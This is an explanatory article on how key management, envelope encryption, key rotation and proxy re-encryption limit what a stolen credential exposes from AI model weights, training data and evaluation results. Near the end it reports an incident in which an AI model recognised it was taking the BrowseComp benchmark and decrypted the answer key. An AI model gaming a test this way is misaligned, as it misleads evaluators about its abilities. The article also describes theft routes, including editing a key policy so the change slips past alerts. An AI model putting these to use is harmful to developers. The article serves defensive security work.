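# Technical access controls that limit what a stolen credential can reveal from frontier AI assets

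## Credentials, keys and the AI assets they open

Technical access controls are the parts of a computer system that determine who may read, copy or use the data in it. Companies that train frontier AI models (those at or near the limit of current capability) rely on these controls especially to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training data, and the often unpublished results of tests on the model. People and programs reach these assets by presenting a credential, such as a password or a key. Companies work hard to prevent credential theft, but it still happens. Access controls can limit the damage by letting the holder of one stolen credential read only a small part of the data, or read it only for a short time.

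### Four kinds of credential

A credential, in the broad sense, is anything a system accepts as proof of the right to act. Definitions vary, even within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its glossary entry for *credential* collects ten, the broadest of which is "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". The *Glossary* for NIST's digital identity guidelines uses a narrower sense, which covers only the record that ties a person's identity to a password or similar proof, not the password itself. Security engineers mostly use the word more loosely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, counts encryption keys, passwords and browser cookies as credentials. The loose sense suits the study of theft, because a thief can use any of these things, but it covers things that differ greatly in what they give the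 thief.

Passwords, session tokens and API keys (the strings that programs present in place of a password) prove identity. A thief who has one can do whatever its holder could do, but only through the same server, which still applies its rules and can log the activity. The owner can end the access by cancelling the credential. In 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, they ran up about $600,000 of model use over three weeks before METR replaced its credentials.

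A decryption key is a secret number that turns ciphertext (encrypted data) back into readable data. Anyone who has both the key and the ciphertext can decrypt it on their own machine, with no server to refuse or record the request. Cancelling the key afterwards does not protect ciphertext that the thief has already copied. RAND gives the example of the Content Scramble System, the encryption on DVDs, which became permanently useless once its decryption key leaked.

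An administrator role lets an account change permissions. A thief usually gets this role by stealing an administrator's password or token, and can then grant access to data that the stolen account has never opened. Some of the experts RAND interviewed described "break glass" access, which gives a few people in operations or legal departments every relevant encryption key for use in an emergency. RAND considered this route especially worrying because it bypasses most other defences and some of the people who have it have little technical training.

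Signing keys are used to issue other credentials or certify them as genuine. Many systems accept a login token if it carries a valid digital signature from a trusted authority, so anyone who has the authority's signing key can create valid tokens for accounts without stealing their passwords. The group known as Storm-0558 did this to Microsoft's Outlook service in 2023 and read the accounts of dozens of organisations. In 2011 a breach of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. After a signing key is stolen, every system that accepts its signatures has to stop accepting them, because resetting passwords does not prevent forgery. The attestation keys inside some processors, which sign statements about what code a machine is running, are also signing keys.

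Thieves also use one kind of credential to get another. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited outdated software on an employee's home computer, recorded the employee's password, and used it to reach the company's sensitive material. The damage a stolen credential can do therefore depends on both what it opens directly and which other credentials it can be used to get.

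### Weights, training data and evaluation results

Weights are the most concentrated of the three assets because everything spent on training ends up in one set of numbers. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND argues that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted copy.

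It is uncertain whether anyone has stolen the weights of a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. But RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Model weights are awkward to lock up because of how developers use them. A computer running a model needs the weights in readable form to compute with them, and popular models run in many places. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are arranged in AI chips' memory, describes serving a model from rented chips, shared data centres and scattered sites, using the same unchanged file for millions of requests. Yet few people need to read that file. Most legitimate uses require only running the model, as RAND points out, so a developer can put a restrictive software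 interface between its staff and the weights.

Training data take up far more space, and many separate jobs read them for cleaning, filtering and training. Much of the material comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it, and a thief gains most from the licensed, private or carefully selected parts. The data can also contain credentials. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. His company makes the scanner, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, but even a fraction of that figure would mean that stolen training data can lead to further thefts.

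Evaluation results consist of scores, transcripts and answer keys. They are small, and many people read them, including researchers, managers and outside testers. Their value depends on secrecy, since a test stops measuring much once its answers circulate. In 2026, METR's public viewer for test transcripts exposed a database query function with a bug that could have let a stranger read unpublished evaluation data. The database also held sensitive model data that METR had loaded by accident. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

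This example uses invented figures for an imaginary developer to show the differences in size. The developer's model has 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each. Its training set is split into 5,000 pieces, or shards, of 100 GB each.

| Asset | Size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |
| Training data | 500 TB | 46 days (13 minutes for one shard) |
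| Evaluation results for one model | 50 MB | 0.4 seconds |

### Encryption and envelopes

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in the memory of a machine computing with them. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends both for weights, along with role-based access restrictions. Data in use are harder to protect because an ordinary processor can compute only on unencrypted data. An attacker who can read the memory of the machine running a model can therefore get the weights without the key to the disk. Protecting data in use takes special hardware such as secure enclaves, which are regions of memory that even the machine's administrators should be unable to read.

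Encryption comes in two forms. Symmetric encryption uses the same key *k* to encrypt and decrypt, so if Enc(*k*, *m*) is the ciphertext of a message *m*, then Dec(*k*, Enc(*k*, *m*)) = *m*. The usual choice is AES, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. Public-key encryption uses a public key *pk*, which the owner can give to anyone, and a private key *sk*, which the owner keeps secret. Anyone with *pk* can produce Enc(*pk*, *m*), but only the owner can use *sk* to recover the message, with Dec(*sk*, Enc(*pk*, *m*)) = *m*. The owner can also sign data with the private key, and others can check the signature with the public key. Public-key operations are slow on large files, so engineers normally encrypt the data with a short symmetric key and use public-key encryption only on that key.

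Encrypting one key with another also underlies the standard way of storing large encrypted files. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the procedure, which for one shard of the imaginary training set runs as follows:

1. The machine that writes the shard generates a fresh random data key of 256 bits.
2. It encrypts the 100 GB with that data key.
3. It sends the data key, without the shard, to a key management service (KMS), which encrypts or "wraps" the data key under a wrapping key that never leaves the service.
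4. It stores the encrypted shard and the wrapped data key side by side, and erases its plain copy of the data key.

To read the shard, a machine fetches the encrypted shard and its wrapped data key, uses the KMS to unwrap the key, and decrypts the shard locally. The bulk data never pass through the KMS. Sending them would be impractical because Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request. Each data key is 32 bytes, so the keys for all 5,000 shards total 160 kB, and a single wrapping key can encrypt them all.

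What a thief can learn now depends on what they steal. A copy of the disk contains only ciphertext and wrapped keys, which reveal little beyond file sizes. A data key decrypts one shard, a five-thousandth of the set, if the thief also has that shard's ciphertext. A login that the KMS accepts for unwrapping opens every shard its permissions cover, although the thief never sees the wrapping key. The wrapping key itself would open every shard in the set.

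With envelope encryption, defenders in effect have to guard a 32-byte key and the logins that can use it, rather than 500 TB of data. This is a large improvement, but something as small as a key can leak more easily. Attackers can sometimes infer data from a machine's power consumption, radio emissions or sound. RAND reports that many experts think these channels are too slow to carry a whole set of weights. The channels could still carry the key that decrypts the weights.

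### Measuring what a theft reveals

The value of a stolen credential to a thief depends mostly on which data it opens, for how long, how fast the thief can extract that data, and in what form.

A credential can open much more data than its owner believes. In 2023 Microsoft published an access token for its Azure cloud that mistakenly covered more than the files the company meant to share. The token exposed 38 TB of data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys.

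How long a stolen credential stays useful depends heavily on detection. METR's thief had three weeks partly because METR's own researchers generate so much model traffic that the illicit use looked normal. If a credential opens *S* bytes, works for *t* seconds and allows transfers of at most *r* bytes per second, the thief can copy no more than the smaller of *S* and *r* × *t*. Over three weeks, an average of 1.1 MB per second is enough to copy all 2 TB of the imaginary developer's weights. Copying the evaluation results at the same rate would take about 45 seconds, so a rate limit that protects weights fairly well does almost nothing for evaluation results. The formula also doesn't help when someone who already has the ciphertext gets the decryption key, since no further data has to leave the developer's systems.

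The form of the data matters most for weights. An ordinary API key lets its holder put questions to a model but gives no access to the weights file. When METR cancelled the stolen key, the thief kept the answers the model had already given but had no model to run. Answers can still pass on some of the model's abilities through distillation, in which someone collects them in bulk and trains a new model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from three US security agencies that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

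An attacker may even be able to recover weights from a model's answers. Researchers have used normal API access to extract one component, the embedding matrix that converts tokens into numbers, from several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about how much further this could go, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Withholding the weight file still deprives a thief of a great deal. For evaluation results, there is hardly any difference between getting the file and getting answers about it, because an answer that gives the model's score reveals the secret itself.

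### RAND's threat model

Much of the current thinking about who might steal weights, and how, goes back to RAND's 2024 study. Its authors interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
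- AI-specific attacks, such as distillation
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

The category of compromised credentials covers tricking employees, guessing passwords, finding exposed secrets and extending access already gained. Undermined access controls include flaws in the encryption or the software, deliberate backdoors, and stolen signing keys, as in the Storm-0558 case. RAND treats the categories as largely independent routes to the weights, so spending heavily to defend against one does not make up for neglecting another. A developer might guard its keys perfectly and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Attackers can also combine routes. In RAND's example, a thief uses an employee's login to reset the counters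 that limit a customer's API use, then distils the model.

The study matches five grades of attacker with five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures for weights and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption; a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit encryption; keys in a key management system; physical security keys for login |
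| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restrictive interface; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output rate; protection of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; no back-up route for recovering keys |

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out detailed requirements for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to withstanding crime syndicates and insiders, roughly the aim of SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security.

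The security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed more about the lower levels than the higher ones. They largely agreed about digital attacks, including stolen credentials, and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed widely about the most capable states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation by such a state. They also disagreed about whether limits on output rate work at all and whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

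Another limitation is that the study covers only weights. It focuses on them partly because they are large and few people need to copy them, which is untrue of evaluation results and only half true of training data. A follow-up paper, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind better models, and identifies 44 attack vectors and another five levels. Such insights are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The paper's central principle is therefore compartmentalisation, which means restricting each piece of knowledge to the group that needs it. Evaluation results probably call for much the same treatment, since an employee can memorise a test score and disclose it without copying any file.

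## Key management services and permission to decrypt

In envelope encryption, a key management service (KMS) wraps and unwraps data keys only for callers its policy allows. Large cloud companies offer such a service, and a developer can also build its own. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude. It describes how a KMS changes the requirement for decrypting a model from "knowing the key" to having authorisation in the KMS's policy.

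Requiring authorisation to decrypt, instead of handing out keys, mostly favours the defender. A developer can limit an authorisation to certain data, log each use of it and withdraw it, none of which is possible once a thief has copied a key. But some accounts have permission to edit the policy that grants authorisation, and a thief who takes over one of them can add themselves to it.

### One unwrapping request

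Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a typical KMS. Suppose Alice, an engineer at the imaginary developer, needs to read shard 421 of the training data. Her machine fetches the encrypted shard from storage, then sends the KMS the shard's wrapped data key and an encryption context, a set of labels such as "Dataset = web, Shard = 421". The labels are not secret, but the KMS ties them to the data key when wrapping it and rejects any later request to unwrap the key with different labels.

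Going by AWS documentation, the KMS has to establish four things before it unwraps the key:

- The request comes from someone who has Alice's login credential.
- Alice has permission to decrypt with this wrapping key.
- The wrapping key is in a usable state, so nobody has disabled it or scheduled it for deletion.
- The wrapped data key is intact and matches both the wrapping key and the labels.

Permission comes from the key's policy, from the account's general access rules if the key's policy lets them apply, or from a grant, which is a separate permission for one user or program. Under AWS's rules, nobody has any permission by default, including the person who created the key and the root user, the login with the widest powers over a cloud account. If the request passes, the KMS returns the data key over an encrypted connection, and Alice's machine decrypts the shard.

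AWS's *Decrypt*, a page of sample log entries, shows what the key management service records when a user asks it to decrypt a data key. One entry shows that a user called Alice decrypted a key at 20:45 on 20 May 2025. It also lists her access key's identifier, her network address, which wrapping key she used and the labels "Engineering" and "Alpha". The service also logs failed requests and why they failed, but it does not log the data key itself.

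If a thief had used Alice's credential, the entry would look the same except perhaps for the network address. The log also records only the unwrapping, not what her machine did with the data key afterwards. Some software keeps a data key and reuses it. Amazon's message-queue service, for example, can reuse one for anything from a minute to 24 hours before it calls the KMS again, according to an answer in the AWS forum thread *documentation on encryption context in contradiction with the behaviour*. Developers can improve the record by choosing precise labels, since the labels in the log identify which data someone opened, as AWS's *Encryption context* notes. The record gets worse if customers exclude KMS entries from a log altogether, which AWS's *Logging Amazon KMS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* says they may do because a busy KMS generates so many.

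### "The weights are encrypted"

It is tempting to argue that because the weights are encrypted, a stolen credential does not reveal them. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Every copy of the weights that the thief can reach is ciphertext.
2. Nobody can read the ciphertext without the data key.
3. The thief can get the data key only from the KMS.
4. The KMS unwraps data keys only for callers its policy allows.
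5. The policy does not allow the stolen credential to unwrap this data key.
6. The thief cannot use the stolen credential to change the policy, or to get another credential that the policy allows.

With 256-bit AES, it is very unlikely that anyone can read encrypted weights without the key. Keeping the weights secret also depends on how the developer has set up its systems, which can fail in several separate ways. A thief can read the weights from an unencrypted backup, or from the unencrypted copy that normally exists when training ends. A server running the model holds readable weights, so a thief who controls that server may not need the KMS. The program that loads the model must have permission to unwrap the data key, so a thief who steals that program's login may be able to decrypt the weights.

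Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a hypothetical attack that defeats the assumption that a thief cannot change the key's policy. The thief takes over an administrator account in the developer's part of the AWS cloud, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and looks up which wrapping key protects them. The thief then edits that key's policy to allow their own account to decrypt, and asks the KMS to unwrap the data key. The attack does not break AES or extract the wrapping key from the KMS, which enforces the edited policy as designed.

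Under the default policy that the AWS console creates, a key's administrators cannot encrypt or decrypt with the key, but AWS warns that they can change the policy to give themselves permission. A thief may not need a key administrator's account, because the default policy also lets the administrators of the whole cloud account control access to the key, as AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains. AWS publishes replacement wording that stops these account administrators from granting access to the key through the account's general permissions. This reduces the number of accounts a thief could use to gain permission to decrypt, but not to zero, because someone has to be able to edit the policy. The developer can also require two people to approve each edit. A rule that the KMS may release keys only to an approved secure enclave does not stop this attack by itself, because a thief who can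 edit the policy can delete the rule.

AWS logs policy changes, so the edit can at least trigger an alarm. The alarm gives more warning if the thief edits the policy before copying the weights, because the copying may take hours. A more careful thief copies the ciphertext first, which may look like a routine backup, then edits the policy and unwraps the data key within seconds, before anyone has read the alert. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict who can copy the encrypted weights, even though the copies are unreadable without the data key.

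### Where the KMS runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS that protects a model. The most convenient is the KMS of the cloud provider that runs the model, in the developer's account. Some of these services have built-in support for enclave rules. But an attacker who steals one administrator account can reach both the ciphertext and the policy. The provider could also bypass the policy, which matters if the developer does not want to trust it.

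The developer can instead run its own KMS on a machine it controls, perhaps with a different cloud provider or in its own building. A thief who has stolen the AWS account can then get the ciphertext but has no policy to edit. The paper says this eliminates the risk of policy edits, which seems too strong. A self-run KMS also has administrators, and the same paper warns that anyone who can edit a decryption policy can in practice decrypt. More accurately, the thief now has to break into two systems. The developer must also secure a connection across an outside network, protect the wrapping keys itself, and write code that correctly checks the signed statements enclaves produce. A mistake in any of these could leave the developer worse off than with a cloud KMS.

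The remaining option is to run the KMS inside the enclave that runs the model, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, as effectively requiring this. It is awkward to build because some enclaves have neither permanent storage nor a suitable source of secret random numbers. Their paper suggests an always-on enclave that keeps its keys in encrypted memory. A power failure would presumably destroy those keys, and the developer would need another protected copy of the weights to recover.

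For particularly risky models, the paper also proposes keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. If the imaginary developer loads its model once a day and connects the KMS for ten minutes each time, a stolen login works for only 0.7% of the day. The benefit is smaller for a popular model, whose servers may start at any hour, and for training data, which many jobs read continuously. Ten minutes is also plenty for a thief who is waiting, since unwrapping a key takes seconds, so this helps most if someone watches the KMS whenever it is connected. The nearest equivalent with a cloud KMS is to disable the key between uses, but a thief with a stolen administrator account could probably re-enable it.

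### How much one key opens

A key's scope is the amount of data it can decrypt. Permissions also have a scope, which can differ greatly from the key's. In the table, a data-cleaning job works on ten of the 5,000 shards in the imaginary training set, and the thief can also get the ciphertext.

| Arrangement | Thief has one data key | Thief has the cleaning job's login | Thief has a key administrator's login |
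|---|---|---|---|
| One data key for the whole set | 500 TB | 500 TB | 500 TB |
| One data key per shard, one permission covering all | 100 GB | 500 TB | 500 TB |
| One data key and one permission per shard | 100 GB | 1 TB | 500 TB |

Giving each shard its own data key doesn't limit what a stolen login can decrypt unless the developer also divides the permissions. The developer can do this with one wrapping key instead of 5,000 by letting the cleaning job unwrap data keys only when the labels in its request name one of its ten shards. But that wrapping key remains a single point of failure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using the same KMS key for too many copies of a model, because a compromise of that key may expose everything it has encrypted.

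Narrow decryption permissions help less when a legitimate user needs everything. A training run that reads all 5,000 shards needs permission to decrypt each of them at some point during the run. A server that runs a model must decrypt all of that model's weights. The developer can still separate permissions by model, so that a login for last year's model cannot decrypt this year's.

### Why a large file needs many parts

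A common way of applying AES to files is Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM), which also detects tampering. It limits how much data can go into one message, meaning one continuous piece of encryption. The limit follows from the way GCM works:

1. GCM processes data in blocks of 16 bytes. For each block it encrypts a 12-byte nonce, a number that must be different for every message, followed by a 4-byte counter. It then combines the result with the data by XOR, a bit-by-bit operation that a second application reverses.
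2. The counter has 32 bits and therefore 2^32 possible values. With a 12-byte nonce, GCM uses the value 1 for the tag that detects tampering and starts encrypting data at 2.
3. The values from 2 to 2^32 − 1 allow 2^32 − 2 blocks. At 16 bytes each, that makes 2^36 − 32 bytes, or 68,719,476,704 bytes, just under 64 GiB.

Smith (2017), in a correction to an internet standard (*RFC Errata*), derives the same figure from NIST's limit of 2^39 − 256 bits. If a message were long enough for the counter to repeat, GCM would mask two different blocks with the same bits. Anyone could then XOR the two encrypted blocks to cancel the mask and learn how the original blocks differ.

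The imaginary developer's weights take up 2 × 10^12 bytes. Each separately encrypted part can hold at most 68,719,476,704 bytes, so the file needs at least 30 parts. Each 100 GB shard of training data needs two. The parts can share a data key as long as each has its own nonce, so splitting a file does not by itself limit a theft. If every part had its own data key, one stolen key would open about 33 billion of the trillion parameters, too few to run the model. But the login that loads the model must be able to unwrap all 30 keys.

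Using many small messages runs into another limit, on the number of encryptions per key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives a maximum of 2^32 when software picks nonces at random, because beyond that the chance of repeating a nonce becomes too high. A repeated nonce can expose the secret value behind GCM's tamper detection. Suppose the developer encrypts its training set in 4 KiB blocks so that jobs can read any block separately. The 500 TB would then need about 122 billion encryptions, 28 times the limit for a single key. With one data key per shard, each key performs only about 24 million. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the same concern about weights, which are very large and which developers may encrypt repeatedly. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a limit of 2^64 encryptions per key for a wider version of GCM, but NIST had not yet drafted the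 standard in June 2026.

### Changing, withdrawing and destroying keys

After a theft, a developer will want to "rotate the keys". People use the phrase for several operations that protect against different things.

The simplest option is to change the wrapping key. When a customer turns on automatic rotation, AWS by default creates new key material every year and uses it for all new wrapping. It keeps the old material so that it can still unwrap older data keys. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* says that rotation does not re-encrypt data, change data keys or help if someone has stolen a data key. AWS recommends against rotation unless a regulation or contract requires it, arguing that rotation adds no security when the old material is kept. This advice relies on wrapping keys never leaving AWS's service. A developer running its own KMS may be less sure that its wrapping keys cannot leak, and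 rotation at least limits how many data keys a leaked wrapping key can unwrap.

A developer can go further and rewrap its existing data keys by unwrapping each one and wrapping it again under a new wrapping key. This is quick because the data keys are small, and the developer can then delete the old wrapping key. But rewrapping does not change the data keys, so a thief who already has one can still read its shard.

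To make a stolen data key useless against the current files, the developer has to re-encrypt the data under new data keys. For files in Amazon's S3 storage, this means reading and rewriting every file. Even at 100 gigabits per second, reading the whole training set takes 11 hours, though reading the weights takes under three minutes. The old data key still decrypts any earlier copies encrypted under it, including copies the thief already has and those in forgotten backups.

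Re-encryption in the ordinary way also exposes readable data to the machine doing the work. Updatable encryption avoids this. The owner gives the storage server an update token, with which the server converts ciphertext from the old key to the new one without being able to read it. One family of schemes uses a keyed function *F* with the property *F*(*a*, *x*) + *F*(*b*, *x*) = *F*(*a* + *b*, *x*). Here *x* is the position of a block in the file, and the ciphertext of a block *m* under key *k* is

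*c* = *m* + *F*(*k*, *x*).

To move to a new key *k′*, the owner sends the token *d* = *k′* − *k*. The server computes

*c* + *F*(*d*, *x*) = *m* + *F*(*k*, *x*) + *F*(*k′* − *k*, *x*) = *m* + *F*(*k′*, *x*),

which is the same block encrypted under *k′*. A thief who has only the old key cannot read the new ciphertext. A thief who has both the old key and the token can add them to get the new key, so the owner has to protect the token and the server has to delete it after use. The server must still process every byte, and functions with this property are slower than AES. Old copies remain readable with the old key, just as they do after ordinary re-encryption.

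Revocation, or removing a login's permission from the policy, stops the thief from unwrapping more data keys with that login. It does not affect data keys the KMS has already unwrapped, whether the thief has them or they are in the memory of a machine the thief controls. If the thief had permission to edit policies, the developer must also look for other logins the thief added.

Destroying a key is the only one of these operations that affects ciphertext the thief has already copied. If the developer deletes a wrapping key and has no other copy, the data keys wrapped under it cannot be recovered, and all data encrypted with them becomes unreadable, including backups and the thief's copy. AWS deletes key material it generated only when the customer deletes the whole key, after a waiting period during which the customer can cancel. Customers who import their own key material can delete it directly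 or set an expiry date. Destroying the key also locks the developer out, so a developer that wants to keep the data must first re-encrypt it under new keys. No key operation helps if the thief already has readable weights, or an unwrapped data key and the ciphertext it decrypts.

### Ciphertext stolen now and read later

A thief who cannot decrypt stolen weights today may keep them in the hope of decrypting them later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list ways this could work, including future compromises of the key management service (KMS) and advances in code-breaking, computing power and quantum computers.

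A future compromise of the KMS is the risk the developer can do most to reduce. A thief who copies the ciphertext will probably also copy the wrapped data key stored beside it. If the KMS keeps every old version of its wrapping keys, someone who steals a login with permission to decrypt could still use it to unwrap that data key ten years later. The developer can prevent this by re-encrypting the weights and then destroying the old wrapping key, provided the thief has not already obtained the unwrapped data key. Annual rotation alone does not help, because the KMS keeps the old wrapping keys.

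Destroying a key gives no protection against advances in code-breaking, because a thief who could break the encryption would not need the KMS. A quantum computer would be a much greater threat to today's common public-key encryption than to 256-bit AES. The weak point may therefore be the connection over which the KMS returns a data key, if the thief has recorded that traffic as well as copying the ciphertext. AWS's sample log entries include an unwrapping request over a connection that adds a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. A later break would matter less for weights, since a model several years old will usually be worth much less than a current one, but personal information in training data may stay sensitive for decades.

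### Answers encrypted beside their key

BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that tests how well AI models find obscure facts on the web, uses encryption without controlling who may decrypt. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for a public version of the test, describes a publicly downloadable file of 1,266 questions and answers. Each entry is encrypted but comes with a "canary", a marker string that also serves as the decryption key. The decryption code is also public, so anyone can read the entries without stealing a credential.

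In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) proposed publishing test data in encrypted form with the key alongside, for example in a password-protected zip file. They call this encrypting with a "public key", but they mean an ordinary key that the publisher makes public. Publishing the key makes sense if the aim is only to prevent accidental copying. AI developers collect training data with programs that copy web pages automatically, and a model trained on a test's answers will get a misleading score. The researchers advise against plain compression because some of these programs unpack compressed files automatically. They also assume that everyone involved wants to keep test data out of training data, and leave defences against cheating to others.

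The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a brief entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic's model recognised that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark and decrypted the answer key by itself. The effect on its scores was small. In one configuration, Anthropic found 11 "unintended solutions", which may not all have involved decryption. When it reran those problems with the leaked material blocked, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

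*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, notes that encrypting a benchmark depends on strong key management and fails if the private key leaks. To protect its own unpublished answer keys, a developer would put the data key in a key management service and allow only the program that marks the answers to unwrap it. Researchers would then see scores but not the answers. Public leaderboards with hidden answers apply a similar idea, but Jacovi and colleagues found that people often avoid them. In a random sample of five datasets with leaderboards from one institute's website, they found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset without submitting results to its leaderboard.

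## Proxy re-encryption: passing on access without sharing the owner's key

A key management service handles data keys in readable form, and its administrators can change who may request them. Proxy re-encryption is a kind of public-key encryption that lets a server pass data on to approved readers without being able to read it. In the better schemes, the server also can't approve new readers.

Such a scheme has three parties. The owner has a key pair, and people who store data encrypt them to the owner's public key. The recipient is someone the owner wants to give access to, and has a separate key pair. The proxy is an intermediary, usually a server, with a re-encryption key that the owner has made for that recipient. It uses this key to convert ciphertext for the owner into ciphertext for the recipient. If *rk* is the re-encryption key and ReEnc the conversion, then for every message *m*

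Dec(recipient's *sk*, ReEnc(*rk*, Enc(owner's *pk*, *m*))) = *m*.

The proxy learns neither *m* nor either private key along the way.

A simpler way to share encrypted data is for the owner to give the recipient a copy of the private key, but the recipient could then read everything anyone encrypts to the owner, and a thief could steal the key from two places instead of one. Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss introduced proxy re-encryption in *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography* (1998). They add that sending a private key encrypted under someone else's public key is not generally secure, because the usual mathematical guarantees may not hold when the message is itself a key.

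The owner could also leave the private key with a server that decrypts each file and encrypts it again for the recipient. Anyone who breaks into that server can read everything. A key management service works similarly, but it decrypts and re-encrypts data keys instead of files.

### The 1998 scheme

The scheme of Blaze and his co-authors is a variant of ElGamal, a well-known public-key system. It uses a large prime *p* = 2*q* + 1, where *q* is also prime, and a number *g* whose powers modulo *p* repeat after *q* steps. ("Modulo *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*.) It is easy to compute *g^a* from *a*, but nobody knows a fast way to get *a* back from *g^a* on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large. The scheme works as follows:

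1. The owner picks a secret number *a* and publishes *g^a*. The recipient picks *b* and publishes *g^b*.
2. To encrypt *m* for the owner, a sender picks a fresh random number *r* and computes the pair (*m·g^r*, *g^(ar)*). The sender gets the second part by raising the owner's public key to the power *r*.
3. The owner decrypts by raising the second part to the power 1/*a*, which gives *g^r*, and dividing the first part by it.
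4. The re-encryption key is *b*/*a*, computed modulo *q*.
5. The proxy raises the second part of the ciphertext to the power *b*/*a*. Since *ar* × *b*/*a* = *br*, the result is (*m·g^r*, *g^(br)*), an ordinary ciphertext for the recipient.
6. The recipient raises the second part to the power 1/*b* and divides, as in step 3.

The proxy never removes the mask *g^r* from the message. It only changes whose private key can compute the mask.

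As an example with small numbers, let *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps because 2^11 = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so calculations on exponents are modulo 11. The owner's secret is *a* = 3, the recipient's is *b* = 7, the random number is *r* = 5 and the message is *m* = 4.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2^5 = 32 modulo 23 | 9 |
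| First part of ciphertext | 4 × 9 = 36 modulo 23 | 13 |
| Second part of ciphertext | 2^(3×5) = 2^15 modulo 23 | 16 |
| Re-encryption key | 7/3 = 7 × 4 = 28 modulo 11 | 6 |
| Converted second part | 16^6 modulo 23 | 4 |
| Recipient recovers mask | 4^(1/7) = 4^8 modulo 23 | 9 |
| Recipient recovers message | 13/9 = 13 × 18 modulo 23 | 4 |

Dividing by 3 modulo 11 means multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Likewise, dividing by 7 modulo 11 means multiplying by 8, and dividing by 9 modulo 23 means multiplying by 18. The ciphertext (13, 16) has become (13, 4), and the recipient has recovered the message 4 without knowing the owner's secret, 3.

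Blaze and colleagues show that an outsider who has the public keys, ciphertexts and re-encryption keys still faces a problem at least as hard as the Diffie-Hellman problem, which experts believe is intractable at realistic sizes. They therefore expected people to publish re-encryption keys. Earlier methods of delegating decryption required the owner to apply a secret transformation to each message.

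This guarantee does not cover the recipient. Anyone who has both the recipient's secret and the re-encryption key can recover the owner's secret by dividing the first by the second: *b* ÷ (*b*/*a*) = *a*. In the example, 7/6 modulo 11 is 7 × 2 = 14, which reduces to 3, the owner's secret. If the re-encryption key is public, as its inventors intended, every recipient can do this from the start. A developer using the scheme would therefore have to keep the re-encryption key secret and trust that no recipient ever obtains it.

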